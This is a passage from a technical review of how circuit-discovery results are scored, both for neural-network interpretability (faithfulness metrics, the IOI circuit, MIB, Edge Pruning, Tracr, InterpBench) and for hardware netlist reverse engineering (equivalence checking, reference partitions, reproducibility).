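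Effects in the minimality test ranged from about 1% to 37% of the network's logit difference. The smallest came from two backup heads, each of which changed the logit difference by 0.04. Because the criterion uses absolute values, a head can also pass by making the circuit worse. For example, after two name mover heads had been removed, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, yet that head counts as necessary.

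### Retesting three published circuits

A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher isolates the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared the procedures of seven earlier analyses and found that no two were the same. They then tested three of the published circuits with several procedures.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular positions in the sentence, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. That test keeps every connection between heads in the circuit, including those they didn't list. When Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted edges instead, the average score rose from 87% to almost 150%, so the version that best matches the published description produces output further from the network's.

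Ablating the heads at all positions, instead of sparing the listed positions, consistently lowered the score. So did replacing a head's output with its value on a single other prompt instead of an average, although this difference was not statistically significant with edge ablation. The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages. It was also higher for sentences that begin "John and Mary" than for those that begin "Mary and John", when John is the giver in both.

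The circuit for the Docstring task originally passed a test of how often the correct argument name ranked first, which happened on 58% of prompts for the circuit and 56% for the whole model. That test ablated heads by substituting values from another prompt. With edge ablation, substituting averages gave much better scores than substituting values from another prompt. Keeping only the positions listed in the original analysis lowered the scores sharply, so the positions it left out are probably important to the circuit.

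The third circuit, in the language model Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with values from a prompt about another athlete instead of with averages. The other athlete always played a different sport, so these values pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. Replacing all activations with averages leaves the model guessing among three sports, so it is right about 33% of the time. The zero does not contradict the researchers who found this circuit, because they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed the model's performance with both kinds of replacement, which supports their claim.

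Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. In IOI, replacing activations with averages keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. If zeros are used instead, that information is lost and the circuit must also determine that a name is needed. They recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is described, with edge ablation for a set of edges and position-specific ablation for a set of positions. They see no generally correct choice between averages and values from other prompts.

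A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure behind it. The same circuit may score 87% under one procedure and 60% under another, so a difference of that size between two papers doesn't necessarily mean that one paper's circuit is better.

### Scores above 100%

A score of 100% means that the circuit matches the network, not that it does the task as well as possible. A circuit can exceed 100% by leaving out components that lower the score of the correct answer. In Wang and colleagues' minimality test, for example, the IOI circuit without its two negative heads has a logit difference of 4.07, or 114% of the network's 3.56. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models read temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%. As the researchers added more components, the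 scores slowly approached 100%, though not steadily.

Later papers usually subtract a baseline. If m is the task metric and ∅ the network with everything ablated, then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The faithfulness score depends on the baseline. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit has 2.8, and the fully ablated network, with replacement values from a prompt with the opposite answer, has −3.5. The plain ratio is 2.8/3.5 = 80%, but f is (2.8 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 90%.

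### What averages hide

A score that compares averages can be perfect even if the circuit is wrong on every prompt. The table shows logit differences for two invented pairs of prompts.

| Pair | Network | Circuit | Score on each prompt | Ratio of averages | Average of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 4 | 9 and −1 | 225% and −25% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3.9 and 0.1 | 3.4 and 0.6 | 87% and 600% | 100% | 344% |

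In the first pair, the circuit's logit difference is much too large on one prompt, and the circuit favors the wrong name on the other. The errors cancel, so both ways of averaging give 100%. In the second pair, the circuit is off by only half a logit on each prompt, but the average of the scores is 344%. This is because the network's logit difference on the second prompt is only 0.1, and dividing by it turns a small error into a large one.

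Wang and colleagues scored faithfulness as a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the scores for individual prompts instead gave substantially higher figures for the same circuit. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

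A researcher could also average the absolute errors across prompts, which gives 5 logits for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Errors on different prompts then can't cancel. They can't cancel with KL divergence either, because it is never negative.

### Faithfulness over many circuit sizes

Larger circuits are usually more faithful. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate f, with the baseline subtracted, at the same ten sizes as for edge AUC, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. They plot it against size and report two areas. If k is the share of edges kept and f(k) the faithfulness of that circuit,

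CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task better, even if they outperform the network. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when every circuit behaves exactly like the network. If f were 1.3 at every size, CPR would be 1.3, a high score, but CMD would be 0.3. A method that leaves out negative heads can therefore do well on CPR and badly on CMD. Mueller and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the components that help a model perform a task, and CMD to reconstruct the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the answer.

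CMD takes the absolute value of the error at each circuit size before adding them up, so opposite errors at different sizes don't cancel. But if f compares averages over prompts, opposite errors on different prompts cancel before CMD takes the absolute values.

The two areas also give very little weight to small circuits. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain all the edges, joining the measured points with straight lines gives a CMD of 0.75, with 0.499 from sizes between 0.1% and 50% and 0.25 from the rest. Mueller and colleagues, who join the points this way, report the same value for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small. If a method's circuits recover nothing at 2% of the edges or fewer but are perfect from 5% upwards, its CMD is 0.019 + 0.015, or about 0.03. This is close to the ideal of 0, although the method fails at every size an analyst could hope to study by hand.

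| CMD on IOI (lower is better) | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small could thus come from a method that finds good circuits at every size or from one that finds them only at sizes above 5%, and readers would need to see the curve to know which.

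The difference between the two EAP rows fits the findings of Miller and colleagues. MIB evaluates all circuits with values from another input, so a method that uses the same values to find its circuits has an advantage. Information flow routes involves no ablation and selects edges by how similar one component's output is to another's input. It did worse than random selection on Llama.

A 2025 competition used the same kind of curve to rank new methods. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable.

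### When overlap fails to predict faithfulness

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov asked whether overlap between two circuits predicts that one can do the other's task. They took circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, each at least 85% faithful on its own task, and ran them on one another's tasks. They measured node overlap with the Jaccard index.

The two measures agree well, with a correlation of 0.86, but much of this agreement comes from easy cases, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks. The agreement breaks down at moderate overlap. For example, the circuits for naming the country of a given capital city and for naming the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds", have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the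 category task.

Overlap is the same in both directions, so no function of it could predict both results. Hanna and colleagues point out that the category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it with other tasks. A single edge can also determine how faithful a circuit is. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP found completely unfaithful circuits until it kept 1,000 edges. The other methods did better because they gave a high rank to the edge from the input to the first MLP block. Many of the heads that EAP selected had no incoming edges, so the researchers had to prune them, which left nothing in the circuits at 100 and 200 edges.

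Hanna and colleagues also discuss using overlap with a hand-found circuit to measure completeness, since faithfulness cannot measure it. They are cautious because hand-found circuits may be unreliable.

### How much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts

The prompts used to find a circuit are a sample, and another sample may give another circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) defines the importance of an edge e as an average over all prompts for the task,

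μ = E[S(e, x, x′)],

where S is the edge's estimated effect on prompt x with replacement values from prompt x′. A discovery method only estimates μ, and the paper notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain the estimate is.

Using too few prompts can put edges of similar importance in the wrong order. Suppose two edges have importances of 0.11 and 0.10, and their effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 prompts, each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge ranks above the stronger one in 36% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, this happens in about one in 5,000 samples. A program that keeps the top k edges of a large network may have many pairs this close near its cut-off.

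*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measured how much circuits vary between prompt samples in four language models. It repeated the search on new prompts from the same distribution and calculated the Jaccard index of the resulting edge sets. EAP with integrated gradients found significantly different circuits on different samples. A new method, CEAP, was at least as stable, with about the same faithfulness. Stability is worth reporting, but it measures only sampling error, and a method with a systematic flaw could return the same wrong circuit every time.

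Faithfulness also depends on the form of the sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for IOI circuits on one form of sentence and tested them on others. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that EAP found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the edges.

| Sentences used to find the circuit | Tested on "Mary and John … John" | Tested on "John and Mary … John" |
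|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John" | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| "John and Mary … John" | −0.25 | 0.12 |
| general two-person sentences | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| passive sentences | −0.47 | −0.02 |

All four circuits score higher on the second form, by between 0.32 and 0.45. Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with Wang and colleagues' circuit. A circuit's score therefore depends partly on the mixture of sentences in the test, even when they all involve the same task. But these EAP circuits score poorly even on the sentences used to find them, so the table is weak evidence of how well a good circuit would transfer.

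### Proving what a block of gates computes

Once hardware analysts have a guess about what a block does, they can check it without sampling inputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, describe the usual construction, a miter, which feeds the same inputs to the unknown block and a known one. An XOR gate compares each pair of outputs and gives 1 if they differ, and an OR gate combines the results. The two blocks are equivalent exactly when the miter's output is 0 for every input.

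Analysts translate the miter into a logical formula and run a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds an input that makes the miter's output 1, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the blocks agree on every input.

The adder in the eight-element example shows how using a solver differs from sampling. Without the carry 5→6, elements 5 and 6 still give the right sum unless both low bits are 1, so they are correct for 12 of the 16 possible inputs. A test that included none of the other four would find no fault. A solver would return a counterexample such as A = 1 and B = 1, for which the block gives 0 instead of 2.

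Errors can also be much rarer. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion cases, so a block that always outputs "not equal" would almost certainly pass a million random tests as an equality checker. Testing it on any pair of equal numbers would reveal the error.

The solver may also fail to finish. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove within 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers match. Another method, which calculates exact output probabilities for specially chosen input probabilities, proved this in four minutes, but its memory use doubles with each added input. Chen and colleagues combined the two methods and, out of 50 industrial problems, solved 23 more than a leading tool did.

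An analyst must also guess the block's boundary and the order of its wires before the check can begin. An 8-bit adder has 16 data inputs, which can be assigned to bit positions in 16! ways. Swapping the two bits at the same position does not change the sum, which reduces the count to about 82 billion assignments. Klix and colleagues use functional clues to narrow these down. For example, the lowest input bit of an adder can affect every output bit, while the highest usually affects only one.

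They built candidate blocks around carry chains, the dedicated wiring that programmable chips use for arithmetic, and checked each candidate against a library of known operations. They verified the function of 94% of the carry chains across their test designs. The verified blocks contained 1% to 91% of a design's combinational gates, and 32% on average. Processors were at the low end because they contain more control logic. A chain counted as verified if the proof worked for at least one setting of its control signals, so a verified block that adds in one mode may do something else in another.

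### What the proof leaves open about boundaries

An equivalence proof relates a block's chosen outputs to its chosen inputs, but does not establish that the block contains the right gates. In the eight-element graph, elements 5 and 6 form an adder. If an analyst added elements 7 and 8 to the block without choosing their outputs, the proof would still hold, even though half of the block would be a comparator.

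Removing every gate that does not affect the chosen outputs solves this problem, but a block whose function has been proven could still get a low structural score against the designer's modules. For example, if the designer wrote two 16-bit adder modules and connected the carry of one to the other, a solver could correctly prove that the combined block is a 32-bit adder. It could also prove that a block inside a multiplier is an adder.

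The proofs also cover only individual blocks. To check the whole algorithm they had recovered from the iPhone chip, Klix and colleagues wrote it as a Python program and compared its outputs with those they had recorded from a working phone. Like the tests used for neural circuits, this comparison covers only a sample of inputs.

### Testing a stated function in a neural network

Faithfulness compares a neural circuit with the network that contains it, but does not test an explanation of what the circuit computes. Wang and colleagues explain IOI as three steps: find all the names, drop the repeated one and output the other. The circuit would be just as faithful if this explanation were wrong.

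A second part of MIB tests such explanations directly. A researcher states an algorithm, picks one of its variables, and proposes where the network stores that variable. For two-digit addition, the variable might be the carried 1. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25, but replaces the activity at the proposed location with the activity found there when the network runs on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the proposal is right, the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

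Mueller and colleagues report how often the network gives the answer the stated algorithm predicts. With a method that learns the location from examples, the carry test succeeded 65% of the time at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. These tests include only problems the network solves correctly without any replacement. The results suggest that a single carry variable at the tested locations is at best a partial account of how these models add. The test can refute a stated function, as an equivalence check can, but it cannot prove one, because it covers only the pairs of problems the researcher tried.

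### Inputs outside the sample

If a circuit and a network give the same answer on 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 0.3% of prompts from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, two name orders, 100 names and short lists of places and objects, which gives at most about 119 million sentences. A researcher could remove the remaining doubt by testing all of them, which is feasible on a model as small as GPT-2 small.

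Such an exhaustive test would still cover only those templates. An adder has a fixed number of input bits, so its full set of inputs is known, but a language model accepts any text, and nobody has specified which texts count as examples of indirect object identification.

Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away, so that the correct name also appears twice. The network's own logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the network preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length was not the cause. In the sentences that repeated Mary's name, the circuit heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never arises in the original templates.

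## When the reference is incomplete, approximate or not unique

A structural score treats the reference decomposition as correct, so any error in the reference carries over into the score. Researchers make references in five main ways, and the references they can be most certain of tend to come from the most artificial systems.

### References from source code and human analysis

Albartus and colleagues call their references for DANA "just approximations". They took the references from the designers' register names, which they kept through synthesis. The names show which register the designer assigned each flip-flop to, but not whether those registers are the best units for understanding the chip.

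Labels traced through synthesis record the origin of every gate only if the synthesis program does not merge logic across module boundaries. Karadağ and colleagues cite the evaluation of GNN-RE, which used netlists without such merging, as an example of overly idealized assumptions.

When researchers find a circuit by hand in an ordinary trained neural network, they have no known true circuit to check it against. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, warn that even careful analyses of this kind can be incomplete or inaccurate. Their example is an influential account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later work had to modify this account before it adequately explained even small models without MLP blocks.

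### References built into a network

Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs written in RASP, a language with transformer-like operations, into the weights of a transformer. Operations that change each position separately become MLP blocks, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. Tracr computes which values each variable can take, builds a block for every operation and arranges the blocks in layers. It also gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

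For the program that calculates the proportion of x's so far, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the result. One MLP block and one attention head perform the whole computation. The model also has an attention layer and an MLP block that do nothing, because a transformer has to alternate the two.

The reference is therefore exact, but most weights in a compiled model are zero, and training does not produce networks like that. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained the compression to preserve the final output and the values at every layer. On a sorting program, the compressed model had almost perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where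 1 means the same direction. The original model had a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. After compression, the compiler's annotations were no longer an exact reference.

*InterpBench* starts from a plan, usually a Tracr program, and trains a new transformer to follow it. The researchers decide in advance which component should carry out each step. During training, they replace a component's value with its value on another input, do the same for the matching step in the plan, and penalize the network if the two outputs differ.

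Training a network to give correct answers, both normally and when a planned component's value is replaced, is not enough to keep other components out of the computation. Suppose a network should calculate 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three components. The planned component outputs 3x + 2, the second outputs x and the third outputs −x. The network's answers are correct, and replacing the planned component's value with its value on another input s correctly gives 3s + 2. The other two components also affect the output, but their effects cancel. *InterpBench* therefore also replaces the values of components outside the plan and penalizes any change in the answer. Replacing x with s in the second component changes the output by s − x, so the network learns to stop using that component.

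The 16 main models passed both tests on every validation input. When the researchers replaced values with averages, only the planned components had an effect, but when they used zeros, some others did too. One explanation is that training allows a component outside the planned circuit to add the same constant for every input, which an average preserves and a zero removes. *InterpBench* acknowledges that its circuits may be "not entirely true", but points out that many researchers consider ablation with zeros unreliable.

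| Reference | Known for certain | Left open | How natural the system is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register names kept through synthesis | the designer's name for each flip-flop | whether another grouping is equally good | real designs, synthesized with standard tools |
| Labels traced through synthesis | the module or operation each gate came from | how to label gates that combine logic from two modules | tidier than many real chips |
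| Neural circuit found by hand | the effects of the ablations that researchers ran | missing and unnecessary parts | ordinary trained network |
| Compiled transformer | every variable and its location | which parts count under a given type of ablation | mostly zero weights, separate dimensions for each variable |
| Network trained to follow a plan | how components respond to replaced values on the tested inputs | constant contributions, and how each component does its step | weights resemble ordinary ones, but the network is tiny and has one task |

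### Several references for one netlist

Meade and colleagues describe three difficulties that remain even when the source code is available. Two designers can write different source code that produces the same netlist, so there may be more than one defensible reference. A signal can belong to several words. And a chip has nested levels, from large blocks through modules to words, each of which an analyst could try to recover. For their own evaluation, however, they assume that each netlist has one correct partition into words.

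A chip with four 8-bit registers shows how much scores depend on this assumption. AH and AL hold the high and low bytes of an address and belong to an address module. RX and TX hold a received byte and a byte to send, and belong to a serial module. The designer could have declared the address as one 16-bit register without changing a single gate. The same 32 flip-flops therefore have three reasonable references, which group them into four registers, three registers with AH and AL merged, or two modules. The table shows NMI, with ARI in brackets.

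| Recovered groups | Reference: four registers | Reference: 16-bit address, RX, TX | Reference: two modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AH, AL, RX, TX | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.86 (0.69) | 0.67 (0.47) |
| AH+AL, RX, TX | 0.86 (0.69) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.80 (0.74) |
| AH+AL, RX+TX | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.80 (0.74) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| AH+RX, AL+TX | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.00 (−0.03) |

The third program recovers both modules perfectly, and the fourth mixes unrelated bytes. Scored against the four registers, both have the same NMI and ARI, and a purity of 0.5. A reference that contains only registers cannot distinguish a correct higher-level grouping from a senseless merger.

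One real case is the OpenTitan security chip's module for HMAC, a method of authenticating messages. Albartus and colleagues expected the module's message buffer to be one 512-bit register, but DANA returned sixteen 32-bit registers, which matched the official specification. In the SHA-3 core, DANA lost points for a similar split because the designer had declared a single register. An analyst with only the netlist might find both splits equally reasonable.

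References for neural networks have levels too. *InterpBench* assigns each step of its simplified IOI circuit to a whole layer of four attention heads. If one head performed all of its layer's computation and a program returned only that head, scoring the result against a reference that lists all four would show three omissions.

### What partial credit would have to specify

One remedy would be to give partial credit for correct groups at a higher level. The reference would then be a tree, with the whole chip at the top, modules below it and registers below those. Somebody would have to set the credit for each level. If only exact matches counted, and registers earned full credit, modules half and the whole chip none, the four programs in the table would score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. This ranking seems sensible, and it gives the last two programs different scores.

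The value of one half has no technical justification, though. An analyst attacking an encryption key needs the exact key register, while someone who only wants to find the encryption module on the chip might count an answer at the module level as fully correct. The weights would therefore have to depend on the purpose of the analysis. Researchers would also have to fix them before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose the level at which their program did best.

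The rule also needs to handle groups that almost match. A natural choice is to multiply the Jaccard index of the two groups by the weight of the level, and to count each recovered group towards whichever reference group gives it the most credit. The complete address module would then get 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If a program left out one bit of AL, the remaining 15 flip-flops would have a Jaccard index of 8/15 with the register AH, so the program would get more credit, 0.53, for making a mistake. A usable rule would have to prevent this, for example by deciding which level each group belongs to before scoring the match.

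### Parts that overlap

Partial credit for levels still assumes that each flip-flop belongs to one register. Meade and colleagues point out that synthesis can merge redundant signals, and that a wire can behave differently depending on control signals. For example, if one bit of AH always equals one bit of AL, a synthesis program may keep a single flip-flop for both. That leaves 31 flip-flops, one of which belongs to two registers.

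Albartus and colleagues put every flip-flop in exactly one group of their reference. Under this rule, the shared flip-flop belongs to only one of its two registers, and a program that assigns it to the other loses points for an equally good answer. A reference with overlapping groups avoids this arbitrary choice, but no partition can match it completely. In the example, the four registers contain 28 pairs each, or 112 in total. An otherwise correct partition puts the shared flip-flop in one register and misses the 7 pairs that the flip-flop forms in the other. Recall over pairs can therefore reach at most 105/112, or 94%, even if every pair the program returns is correct.

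A fair comparison would need programs that can return overlapping groups and a score that accepts them. Until then, researchers could report how many elements belong to more than one group, or calculate the score with and without those elements. Either would show whether overlap accounts for little or much of the error.

### Function does not fix structure

A better test of function would not settle which reference is right, because even an equivalence proof does not determine a block's boundaries. A chip at least has the modules its designer wrote, though the netlist may no longer contain enough information to recover them. A trained network has no such history, so an explanation of it can be uniquely correct only if the network's internal computation fits that explanation and no other.

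XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm calculates it as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and another as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). They agree on every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. But their intermediate variables differ, so a researcher might hope to distinguish them by intervening inside the network.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria of interpretability research lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their first network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They enumerated its subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

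They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate. An interpretation was valid if the neuron's activation separated the cases in which the gate outputs 0 from those in which it outputs 1. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, so the activation is 0, 1 or 2. If an analyst treats everything above 0.5 as a 1, the neuron is an OR gate. With a cut-off of 1.5, it is an AND gate. The neurons in the next layer have to fit the interpretation the analyst chose, which rules out some combinations but evidently leaves many.

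Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that might store the intermediate variables. They tested each candidate location with the same kind of replacement as in MIB's carry test. Both algorithms passed perfectly, at 159 locations or combinations of locations.

As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

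The counts probably exaggerate how many substantially different explanations there are. A circuit with an added edge counts separately even if the edge does not change its answers, and the same algorithm at two locations counts twice. The circuit search also checks only whether the answers are right. It does not apply Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which might reject circuits that leave out a backup route. These objections do not explain why two different algorithms passed the intervention test in the same network.

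It is less clear what happens in larger models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the rest of the network, which is still far from a language model. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why it would.

An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so, even if it isn't the only one. But a reference for a structural score normally lists only one circuit, so a program that returns another valid circuit loses points.

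### Equally faithful circuits with different edges

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns which edges to keep. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1. An edge carries its normal value at 1, its value from another input at 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Training adjusts all the numbers together to keep the outputs close to the whole model's, while a penalty removes more and more edges. Finally, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1.

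On an IOI dataset with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with less than half as many edges. Edge Pruning's circuit left out 98.8% of the model's edges, and ACDC's left out 96.8%. In a separate comparison with 96.6% of the edges removed, the KL divergence from the whole model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP.

This advantage hardly appears in a comparison with circuits found by hand. For IOI, the AUC over nodes was 0.826 for Edge Pruning and 0.811 for ACDC. For the year task, Edge Pruning was again more faithful, but ACDC had the higher AUC, 0.960 against 0.925. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that manual circuits may not be optimal, because researchers found them by ablating components one at a time, without considering how ablations interact. That may be right, but the AUC is also compatible with Edge Pruning having found a different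 route through the model.

They also ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks, changing only the random starting values. The circuits for each task were similar in size and faithfulness but shared only some of their edges. The Jaccard index between two runs was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 for IOI and the year task. It was lower, between about 0.4 and 0.5, for the third task, in which the model chooses "he" or "she".

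Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, which is 67% for an index of 0.5 and 82% for an index of 0.7. If one run served as the reference for another, precision and recall would both be between 67% and 82%, even though neither circuit reproduces the model better. A program that scored 75% against a single reference might therefore have made mistakes, or it might have found an equally good circuit.

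This variation also makes it harder to measure how much the circuits for two tasks overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues searched CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model with 3.9 million edges, for circuits that evaluate logical expressions. They found one circuit of 1,041 edges for prompts with an instruction and one of 1,464 edges for prompts with worked examples. The two share 653 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.35. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism in both cases, and the shared edges alone perform well above chance. But some of the difference between the circuits could come from the random starting values, since two runs on the same task can also differ in many edges.

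### How far a constructed reference helps

One reply to these problems is that a constructed reference does not depend on anyone's interpretation. If Tracr places a variable in a particular dimension and a recovery program cannot find it, the program has missed something that is certainly there. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without constructed models to building a microscope without being able to look at a familiar object.

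Edge Pruning recovered every edge of two models compiled with Tracr, one that calculates the proportion of x's and one that reverses a list, and added no others. This shows that the method can find a circuit when there is a clear one to find. But in GPT-2 small it returned a different circuit for every new set of starting values. Perfect recovery in a compiled model is therefore no evidence that the circuit found in an ordinary model is unique or correct. Lindner and colleagues, who introduced Tracr, describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar and not a full validation.

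Failures are not always easy to interpret either. ACDC had a poor AUC on the list-reversing model when it replaced activations with values from another input, but a perfect AUC when it replaced them with zeros. Even a compiled model can hold the same information in two places. In the model that calculates the proportion of x's, the input already has a dimension for the token x, and the first MLP block copies this information to a new dimension. A researcher looking for the variable "this token is an x" could change the model's answer by intervening on either dimension. If the reference listed only the new dimension, finding the input dimension would count as an error.

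*InterpBench* presents its models as a worst-case test, arguing that a method which fails on them will not give faithful results in the largest language models. This claim is too strong, because the training may have created difficulties that ordinary models do not have. The researchers found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them until every validation test succeeded. They suggest that this could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC. Either method might do better in a network with normal gradients.

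Each model in the benchmark also has only one task, so the benchmark cannot test whether a program can separate two circuits that share components, which the program would often have to do in a language model. Researchers could build models with several overlapping circuits, and *InterpBench* proposes something close to this as future work.

### Whether others can recompute the scores

A reference is of little use to researchers who cannot obtain it. Karadağ and colleagues checked the published material behind the 187 hardware papers in their survey. Only 31 papers reported any public programs, images or data, and two of them shared the same material, so there were 30 artifacts. Of these, 24 were fully available, one was partly available and five were inaccessible. All 20 available programs ran, but only six ran without problems.

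The team could test 18 papers and reproduced the key results of seven, which is 4% of the papers surveyed. Besides missing scoring programs, the main obstacle in the other cases was a lack of materials such as netlists, chip images or labelled data. The team spent at least six hours on each artifact before giving up, but did not ask the original researchers for help.

The survey's table marks both DANA and GNN-RE as not reproduced, even though their programs are available. The published results may still be correct. DANA's DES scores follow from the group sizes that its paper describes, and GNN-RE also did well when Cai and colleagues retrained it on its original designs, but these checks cover only some of the published figures. The survey team did reproduce the key results of seven papers, including Klix and colleagues' analysis of the iPhone chip.

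Karadağ and colleagues call for public benchmarks that combine each netlist with gate labels, the module hierarchy, the source code and the specification. Publishing the hierarchy would also help researchers score recovered groups at more than one level. If the DES source has a module for each round, for example, they could score DANA's 120-bit groups against the rounds as well as against the individual registers.

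## The same mistakes scored by every metric

An invented netlist of 100 gates allows the scores to be compared on the same mistakes. Module A has 50 gates, B has 40 and C has 10. B and C carry out one task together, and A does something else. C is a controller that inverts B's answer for one input in 100 and otherwise passes it on unchanged. A single wire from B to C signals when to invert. Five of B's gates back up five others by doing the same work, and either set is enough.

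### Seven results for one netlist

Five programs each make one mistake, and two more return a trivial grouping. For the label scores, each group is labeled with the module that supplies most of its gates. Label accuracy then equals purity, so the two share a column. Macro recall is the share of each module's gates that get the right label, averaged over the three modules. For the task, the returned subgraph consists of every group in which at least half the gates belong to B or C. The last column shows how often this subgraph, run alone, gives the same output as the whole chip.

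| Result | Purity and label accuracy | NMI | ARI | Macro recall | Node precision | Node recall | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C absorbed into B | 0.90 | 0.847 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| C absorbed into A | 0.90 | 0.833 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 99% |
| A split in half | 1.00 | 0.845 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| five backup gates of B placed in A | 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 100% |
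| correct groups, wrong wire from B to C | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 98% |
| one group for everything | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| one group per gate | 1.00 | 0.340 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

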